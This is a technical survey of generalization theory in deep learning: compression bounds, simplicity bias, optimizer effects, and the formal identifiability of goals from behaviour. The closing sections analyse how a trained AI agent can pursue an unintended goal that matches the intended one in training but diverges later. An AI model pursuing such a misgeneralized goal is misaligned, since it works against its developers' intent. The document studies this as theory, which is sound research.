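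Ordinary fine-tuning produces changes that are far too long for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary adapter (a small set of added weights). They then trained a student to imitate the teacher, starting from the same base model but adjusting only a very small set of numbers, which they finally rounded to five possible values. On average, the student's adapter was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

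The bounds were within 6–11% of the student's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They were 9–51% above the base model's accuracy, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, memorized training questions cannot explain the improvement. The guarantee covers only the rounded student, not the more accurate teacher.

Using a teacher also gave a higher, and therefore better, bound. When Zhu and colleagues instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the small set of numbers, the bound was 15% lower on average. The bound depends on the final change and not on the search that led to it, so a developer can search with a large model and have only the small one count toward the bound.

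One assumption is that new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Another is that the base model does not depend on the training questions, which is hard to ensure when the questions are public and the base model was trained on much of the internet.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, took compression further. They fine-tuned judges, which are models that classify the output of other models as safe or unsafe. In their most extreme design, the change to a judge with 8 billion parameters takes only 80 bits to describe. They obtained non-vacuous bounds from as few as 792 examples. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, their most compact adapters had guaranteed error rates of 17–23%, while bounds for ordinary adapters were vacuous. However, the compact adapters' test error was 2.1 to 6.7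 points higher than that of ordinary adapters. Across five judges, the bound's tightness depended more on the number of bits needed to describe the change than on the size of the underlying model.

An 80-bit change can store very little of the training data, so its tight bound is unsurprising. Almost all the information in the judge is in the base model, which the bound takes as given. Such bounds limit how much fine-tuning can have overfitted, but they do not explain why the base model generalizes.

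### From the stand-in back to the original

We may learn little about a model from a tight bound for its compressed version, because the two may behave differently. Than and Phan therefore propose a bound for unaltered networks. They divide the space of inputs into regions and count how many training examples fall in each. For a large image network with a measured error of 20%, they report a bound of 30%.

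There is reason to doubt this result. The version of the bound they compute adds to the training error an amount that depends on the regions and the counts, but not on the network. The bound would add the same amount for a network that had memorized random labels for the same images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network with a training error of about 5% on randomly labeled ImageNet pictures had a test error of nearly 100%, so a valid bound of this form would have to add about 95 percentage points.

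Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take a safer route. The original network's error rate can be no higher than the stand-in's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires new examples but no labels for them. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they obtained:

| Model | Measured test error | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed stand-in | 15% | 20% |
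| Original network | 6% | 35% |

The original model is better than the stand-in but has a worse guarantee, because without labels the method has to count every disagreement between them as a possible mistake by the original, even when the original is right.

The stand-in's bound is also less informative than it looks. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the stand-in on half of the data, without adding a penalty to the bound, and computed the bound from the rest. The best bound came from a compressed change so small that it barely improved the network, if at all. Their tightest bound for the original network, about 17%, used a stand-in that they trained without compression on a random part of the data and tested on the remainder. This is ordinary held-out testing, like the bound Kawaguchi and colleagues proposed.

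### Do short descriptions explain generalization?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also co-wrote the paper on requential coding, thinks the old theory was sufficient all along. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." In his view, a learner can generalize with an enormous hypothesis class as long as it has a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some solutions without ruling out the others. He thinks the mistake was to assume that the class had to be small.

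Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, because the higher terms would only add to the penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms and fits the noise exactly. It can therefore memorize noise and still predict well on structured data, as the image networks did. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network, to reproduce the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fits every wrong label, and its predictions get steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rises.

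Description-length bounds can also follow double descent. Past the interpolation threshold, larger networks fit the training data about equally well but can be compressed further, so their bounds improve.

Wilson is right that learning theory as a whole did not fail when capacity bounds did. The weakness of his argument is that he chose the polynomial's penalty himself, whereas nobody wrote a preference for short descriptions into an ordinary neural network. He acknowledges this gap and says it is a "fascinating open question" why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly.

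Critics of the bounds point out that a description-length bound would be equally valid if somebody had found the weights by luck. This is useful for certification, as Zhu and colleagues' use of a teacher shows, but the bound takes the short description as given. It does not explain why gradient descent found a function with a short description when functions with much longer ones fit the training data just as well. The bound that tracked test error in Zhang and Louis's experiments has a similar limitation.

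This objection is sound, but the bounds still have some value as explanations. They replace the question of why a network predicts well with the question of why it is simple, and they quantify how much simplicity is enough, which is more than capacity bounds could do.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the next step requires a different kind of theory. They think it likely that learning is a form of compression and that networks are biased towards simple functions, but say that researchers still have to work out how training produces the compression and the bias. They propose studying training as physicists study motion, an approach they call "learning mechanics". It would aim to predict typical outcomes, whereas classical bounds limit the worst case.

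Hastie and colleagues' formula for linear regression is a small example of such a prediction, since it gives the actual error at each model size. Simon and colleagues include a practical example. Engineers used to need a new learning rate (the size of each training step) whenever they made a network wider. Theorists studying very wide networks worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same, and engineers can now tune a small network and use the result for a large one.

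A theory of typical behaviour is less general than a bound. Hastie and colleagues' formula depends on assumptions about how the features are distributed, and a different distribution can change which model size is best. A description-length bound holds with a stated probability for any distribution, as long as the examples are independent draws from it. A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular model therefore still needs a bound or a test set, even if a theory of typical behaviour would be more useful for understanding how the model came about.

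That theory is also far from complete. Simon and colleagues list as open problems whether deep learning minimizes any measure of complexity and, if it does, whether that measure is description length, the size of the weights or something else. Researchers have precisely described the bias towards simple functions only in very specific settings.

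## Why does training pick solutions that generalize?

A network's bias towards simple functions cannot come from the training data alone, because all the functions that fit the data fit them equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this precise with a No Free Lunch theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Such theorems show that no learner beats chance on average over all possible problems. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and we have seen its values on m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with what we have seen. At any unseen input, these functions split equally among the k values, with k^(n−m−1) functions taking each value, so the data give no reason to prefer one prediction over another.

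In their example, a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. We want to know its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and the same number of them (19^15) give each possible answer. Most people would guess the function x, which gives 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits, and it gives 9.

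The function x belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, and the cubic belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 19² = 361 members, so uniform convergence, through the finite-class bound, gives both functions the same guarantee. A small class protects against overfitting, but the theory doesn't identify which small class contains a good approximation to the truth. Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose we draw at random from the functions that fit the training data until one passes a test on new inputs. Its values on the remaining inputs are still random.

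The past success of straight lines doesn't justify preferring them, because the theorem also applies to past experience. If we treat each problem as an input and its solution as the function's value, the solutions to past problems leave every solution to the next one equally open. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature computes one function and survives a day only if that function returns the day's input unchanged. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance.

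### A preference for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues argue for starting with a bias towards short computer programs. The standard version, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every possible program as a predictor, gives a program of K bits a weight of about 2^(−K), and takes the weighted average of the predictions. This average gives any outcome at least the program's weight times the probability that the program gives it. For a K-bit program, the average's total loss in bits is therefore at most about K more than the program's, however long the data. Over a million predictions, a 1,000-bit program can beat the average by at most about 0.001 bits per prediction. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so Solomonoff induction is an ideal rather than a practical method.

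Description-length bounds use similar weights, and both face the objection that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. For any prior, some language gives the shortest descriptions to the solutions that prior favours, so a preference for simplicity rules out nothing until we choose a language.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner has access to before the data arrive. *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can retrieve it with a one-line command. They prove that a predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only if its code already contains additional information about the data, and that no short program can create such information. In the example, it is easy to write a program that settles on x after the first observation, but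 one that picked out the cubic before seeing all three would need equivalent information built in.

This reply makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the predictions may still be wrong. The theorem shows only that no method available to the learner would have done much better. It doesn't show whether gradient descent on a neural network comes close to this ideal.

### Random parameters mostly give simple functions

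Some network functions come up far more often than others when we draw parameters at random, because many more parameter settings produce them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measures this in a small network, with ten layers of 40 units, that answers yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2^128 possible sets of answers, or about 3 × 10^38, and each is a different function. The researchers drew parameters 100 million times, wrote each resulting function's answers as a string, and estimated the function's complexity K by how much a standard compression method shortened the string. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

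The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random from all of them is almost always complicated. In the network, the probability of producing any particular function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth, so random parameters produce simple and complicated functions about equally often. If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions with 100 more bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times more likely.

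To test whether this bias affects trained networks, the researchers weakened it by using larger random starting weights, which make complicated functions more likely in networks with the tanh activation function. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. Networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8 predicted simple targets much worse than networks with a standard deviation of 1. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

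The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random parameters by an estimate of how well functions at that level could fit the training data. These predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 runs of stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where this calculation is infeasible, larger starting weights and more layers also raised the test error. That evidence is weaker because changing the starting weights changes the course of training as well as the distribution of random functions.

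### How a large network contains a small one

This bias arises partly because large networks can imitate small ones in many ways. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that draws its parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues analysed such a learner in 2024 for weights restricted to a fixed list of values, and *Deep lifts* extends their result to continuous weights.

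Suppose a small network with w units in each of d layers computes the true function, and we want a larger network with W units in each of D layers to do the same. We can use w units per layer to copy the small network and set the biases of the other units so that they always output zero. A unit that outputs zero doesn't affect the next layer, so its outgoing weights can take any values. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, this leaves about 99% of the weights free. The remaining weights only have to lie within certain ranges, so the small network corresponds to a region of the larger network's parameter space rather than a single point.

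A function with test error t fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)^n, or roughly e^(−tn). The volume of badly generalizing settings that fit the data therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows, while the region that copies the small network stays the same size. By comparing the two volumes, Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the random learner's test error is at most about

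w · d · W · D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here an error means missing the true value by more than a set tolerance. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 200,000, although the larger network has about ten million weights. Counting functions would suggest that this learner should fail, but most of the functions that fit the data take up very little of the parameter space.

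The theorem also covers data with m corrupted labels, for which the bound becomes about W · d · (wD + m)/n. This bound is informative only when corruption is rare. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the network in the example gets a vacuous bound of at least 20, before constants and logarithms. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by drawing parameters at random. They study this learner because it has no optimizer, so any success must come from the architecture and the data.

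### Does gradient descent add anything?

According to the volume hypothesis, parameter settings that generalize well take up most of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data, so almost any search would find one. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with several methods that use no gradients. The simplest is guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until a setting classifies every training example correctly. The paper found that, with few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, and concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

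In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed the similar accuracy of gradient descent and guess-and-check to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized gradient descent. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, gradient descent reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is already close to zero and training almost stops. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed about the same because multiplying all the weights in one of this network's layers by a positive number doesn't change which class gets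 the highest score.

This comparison also limits how much the simplicity of random functions can explain. Rescaling the weights left the distribution of random functions unchanged but raised gradient descent's accuracy by nearly 13 points. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. At least with 16 examples, gradient descent therefore finds solutions that generalize better than typical solutions that fit the training data.

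Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet and two other kinds of network, using at most 32 training examples. Wider networks did better with gradient descent but about the same with guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check, and the same or worse with gradient descent, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with larger training sets.

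Theoretical work from 2025 reached a different conclusion for matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear step between them. Guess-and-check generalizes worse as these models get wider and better as they get deeper. The width result was apparently the first proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent. The effect of size on random solutions therefore seems to depend on the kind of model, and experiments on small image classifiers cannot establish it for networks in general.

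### From 30 examples to 600

Guess-and-check becomes impractical as the dataset grows. Pure guessing would get 32 yes-or-no labels right about once in four billion attempts, and 600 labels with ten classes about once in 10^600. Networks need fewer attempts than pure guessing, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore used a method other than guess-and-check to estimate how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy.

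Every weight in the networks was either +1 or −1. The base network had one convolutional layer, 64 hidden units and 75,958 weights. The deeper one had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights in total, and the wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

The method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk through the possible networks. Each step proposes flipping some of the weights, usually three to nine. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each pair of accuracies, and is more likely to accept moves towards pairs with low estimates. Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all the pairs about equally often, the estimates reflect the true relative numbers. The longest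 run took 645 hours.

The "random" column gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. The other two columns give the average test accuracy after training with the Adam optimizer, either on all examples at once (GD) or on small batches (SGD).

| Dataset | Training examples | Network | Random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
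| MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% |
| MNIST | 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| MNIST | 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| MNIST | 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Base | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
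| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 32.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Wider | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Base | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 61.5% | 72.8% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Wider | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Base | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 65.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Wider | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

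Random solutions were far more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing, even with 30 examples, so the architecture explains some of the generalization. Gradient training did better in every row, by 17 to 30 points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues think this shrinking advantage reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with experiments by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical solutions often did as well as or better than those from gradient descent. On their account, the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, because the solutions that fit the data become more similar in test accuracy as the dataset grows.

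The trend is less clear than the summary suggests. Between 300 and 600 examples, the advantage grew in four of the twelve comparisons. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 training examples from MNIST, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST. The experiment supports a shrinking gap in accuracy, but it doesn't show that random solutions would eventually match trained ones.

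Greater width slightly improved random solutions in five of six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and greater depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences to the particular networks and datasets. They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the true function, so saying that good solutions take up a large volume comes close to restating that learning succeeds. They prefer to start from the bias towards simple functions, which one can measure without knowing the true function. This bias explains why good solutions take up a large volume when the true function is simple.

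### What remains unknown for current models

Pakman and colleagues' largest network had about 152,000 weights, each with two possible values, and they trained it on at most 600 images. Current language models have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens. Nobody has measured what a typical solution looks like at that scale. It also isn't clear which solutions to sample, because these experiments all considered networks that fit their training data perfectly, and a large language model probably lacks the capacity to do that. Dziugaite and Roy (2025) avoid the need for a perfect fit by analysing networks drawn at random with a probability that depends on each network's loss, but their theory still describes random draws rather than gradient descent.

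The evidence that random parameters give simple functions also comes mostly from small classifiers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* offers this bias toward simple functions as an explanation of why large networks generalize at all, but leaves open why some generalize much better than others. It suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds, partly through the features networks learn during training. Researchers understand this process poorly even in simplified, infinitely wide networks.

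Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that modern models approximate Solomonoff induction. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the output of randomly generated programs, and it learned to predict new sequences of this kind. By the No Free Lunch theorem, the training sequences alone cannot explain why it succeeded on new ones, so the network must have had a suitable bias before training. A small network can encode a small logic circuit, which suggests a link between a preference for small networks and a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for the optimizers people actually use.

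## What have formal theories of goal identifiability proved?

The term "goal identifiability" is used for two different questions. The first is whether an observer can work out the goal an agent already has by watching it. The second is which goal a system still in training will get from its training signal. Most of the theorems are about the first question, because they come from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Worries about the goals of AI systems are mostly about the second, so the theorems apply to them only with a further argument about how training works.

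### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. In training, there is always a coin in cell 5, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving there. "Reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" both fit this reward. So does every weighted mixture of the two, which pays w for arriving at the coin and 1 − w for arriving at cell 5, with w anywhere between 0 and 1. The goals come apart when somebody moves the coin to cell 1:

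| Goal | Coin in cell 5: reward for cell 5 | Coin in cell 1: reward for cell 1 | Coin in cell 1: reward for cell 5 | Best direction with coin in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin (w = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| Mixture with w = 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| Mixture with w = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | right |
| Reach cell 5 (w = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |

One episode with the coin in cell 1 could separate these goals, but ten million more with the coin in cell 5 would not. If reaching cell 1 earned the full reward of 1, the training data would rule out every mixture except w = 1. An observer who saw only the agent's movements would learn less, because an agent that turns left could have any w of at least 0.5.

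The ambiguity is harmless if the coin will always be in cell 5 when people use the system. If the coin might move, the observer and the learner face different problems. The observer may be watching an agent that already has a definite w, but the agent's movements in training do not reveal it. The learner does not yet have a definite w, and because the reward does not determine it, some other feature of training must.

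### Which rewards fit an agent's behaviour?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the observer knows how the environment works, that the agent behaves optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. The reward function must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which require that in each state no other action leads on average to a more valuable next state. If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so does any mixture of them, as in the corridor. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

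To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are zero in most states. These preferences are a sensible inductive bias that the designers chose. The observed behaviour does not imply them, and Ng and Russell noted that other choices might work too.

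Other ambiguities are harder to spot than a reward of zero. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. Potential shaping replaces the reward R for a step from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 in cell 3 and zero elsewhere. Shaping then adds a bonus of 9 for entering cell 3 and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. Later penalties cancel the bonus, even though it looks like a strong desire to visit cell 3. If the agent leaves on the next step, the penalty is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of entry. If the agent stays forever, it loses 1 at every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 9. In general, shaping lowers the total discounted reward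 of every policy by the potential of the starting state, so it never changes which policy is best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several kinds of data, what an observer with unlimited data still cannot determine about the reward function. In addition to shaping, they define S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for a step's possible random results while keeping their average the same. Suppose a step to the right succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips and stays put. One reward function gives 0 in either case. Another gives 100 for a success and −900 for a slip. Both average zero, because 0.9 × 100 equals 0.1 × 900, so the same actions are optimal under both.

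An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action and β sets how reliably it chooses better actions. If β is 1 and the agent chooses the better of two actions 73% of the time, their Q values differ by 1; if it chooses the better one 88% of the time, they differ by 2. A perfect agent would choose the better action every time in both cases, so its behaviour would not reveal how much better that action was.

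The next table lists what each kind of data leaves undetermined. The last two columns show whether all the remaining candidates agree with the true reward function in the environment that produced the data.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every equally good action | Everything except which actions are best | Yes | Rarely |
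| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons between whole runs | At least the same, and the scale of the rewards | Not always | Not always |

Error-free comparisons do badly because they only rank the runs. If run A beats run B and B beats run C, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether an even chance of A or C is better than B for certain. Agents face such choices whenever the results of their actions are random.

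The ranking of all policies matters to a developer who uses the inferred reward function to train a new system, since training may not find the best policy. Suppose one reward function subtracts 100 for entering cell 2 and another does not. A perfect agent in the middle of the corridor walks straight to the coin under both. But an agent that wanders into cell 2 before collecting the coin scores higher than one that never moves if there is no penalty, and far lower if there is.

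*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that for a noisy agent the remaining ambiguity is harmless, as long as the environment stays the same and the observer has the right model of the agent. A wrong value of β is also harmless, because it only rescales the rewards. If the observer needs to know only which policies are best, the model can be wrong in other ways too, as long as the agent has some chance of taking any action and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any error.

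### When the environment changes

The guarantees no longer hold if a developer infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another, even if the two are very similar. Suppose the chance of slipping rises from 10% to 11%. The reward function that gives 100 for a success and −900 for a slip now averages 89 − 99 = −10, so the reward for a step appears to be −10 when it should be 0. If the rewards for success and slipping were a thousand times larger, it would appear to be −10,000.

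A different discount factor has a similar effect on shaped rewards. Suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for the corridor agent with a potential of 10 in cell 3, while the shaped rewards stay the same. Leaving cell 3 to get the coin gives a reward of −10, then 1 a step later, for a discounted total of −9.5. Staying in cell 3 forever gives −1 per step, for a discounted total of −2. The best policy under the shaped rewards is now to stay in cell 3 forever, although the best policy under the original reward is still to fetch the coin.

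Skalse and Abate prove that these examples are typical. They measure the difference between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. If the probabilities of moving between states change at all, every reward function has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour in the old environment but differs from it as much as possible in the new one. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Both results apply to optimal agents and to the two standard models of noisy agents.

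Moving the coin is a simpler case because the agent never reaches a state with the coin in cell 1 during training, so the data can't constrain the reward there. Skalse and colleagues note that when the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward function depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

The results for small changes rely on strange candidate reward functions, such as one that subtracts 900 for an accident and makes up for it with rewards for success. We can rule out redistribution by allowing only reward functions that depend on the state and the action, not on the random result, and rule out shaping by allowing only those that reward a single kind of step. Either restriction helps only if the true reward function also satisfies it.

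More varied data also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, for a certain kind of noisy agent, observing it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity. The corridor example shows why a second discount factor helps, because the bonus of 9 and the penalty of 10 cancel only when γ is 0.9.

### Goals and irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the agent's policy.

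Suppose the agent in the corridor always walks right. It may want to reach cell 5 and plan well, want to avoid cell 5 but always pick the worst action for that goal, or want nothing and walk right regardless. Every reward function fits this behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, since each of these pairs can match whatever it does there.

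Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, although it is how Solomonoff induction escapes the No Free Lunch theorem when it makes predictions. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The simplest pair that fits the agent produces the agent's policy when its planner is run on its reward function. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair, such as one with zero reward and a planner that always follows the policy, or one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy chooses. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c more complex than the simplest pair.

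A similar argument applies to the opposite goal. If (p, R) fits, then so does the pair made up of −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. The reversal takes very little code, so the complexities of "wants R" and "wants the opposite of R and is perversely irrational" differ by at most c.

Like other results about description length, these depend on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which c is small. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior weight, an explanation that is 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its weight. Under that weighting, the conclusion matters in practice only if c is a few bits, so that an explanation "at most c longer" has comparable weight.

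Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the description would contain judgments that behaviour does not settle. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational.

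Because of this ambiguity, an observer who tries to help the agent get what it wants could use the wrong reward function and do great harm. The ambiguity doesn't make the agent harder to predict, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy (what it would do in every situation), and all the candidate pairs produce that policy. Their theorem therefore concerns AI systems that try to learn what people want. It doesn't imply that an AI system's own behaviour in new situations is hard to predict.

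### Can an observer predict what an agent will do?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study prediction directly by asking which of an agent's decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the training environment, and that the agent maximizes a measure of success that the observer can see.

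In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B works for half of them. Now suppose doctors give every patient a second drug that brings blood pressure into that range. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond after this change, so the system's model could put the success rate of treatment A anywhere from 40% to 100%, and that of treatment B anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer cannot rule out either choice.

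In general, when there is no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if the lowest possible success rate of some alternative is above the highest possible success rate of that decision. If more than two thirds of the training patients had been in the blood pressure range, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment B. Observing the system in several environments narrows the ranges of possible success rates further. But if the system learns that some part of the environment has changed and not how, the observer cannot rule out anything.

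In this example the observer knows the system's goal and is uncertain only about its beliefs. The system could then rate treatment A anywhere from 40 points worse than treatment B to 80 points better. If the system might have adopted a different goal, and the observer assumes nothing about how the two goals are related, the data again rule out nothing. If the observer instead assumes that a treatment that succeeds by the official measure has at least a 90% chance of also succeeding by the system's own, the range is from 64 points worse to 82 points better. Bellot and colleagues therefore offer partial prediction, but an observer has to justify the assumption that links the two goals.

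### From the observer to the learner

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a theorem about the learner. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it meets two conditions:

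- In every training situation, it follows a policy that is optimal for the intended goal.
- In new situations, it follows a policy that is optimal for some other goal and does very badly by the intended one.

An agent whose goal is to reach cell 5 meets both conditions when the coin moves to cell 1. The definition is stricter than Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires competence but not perfection.

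The theorem assumes a training method that may output any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is that the two goals have the same optimal policies in training, so an agent that pursues the other goal perfectly everywhere is also optimal in training, and the method may output it.

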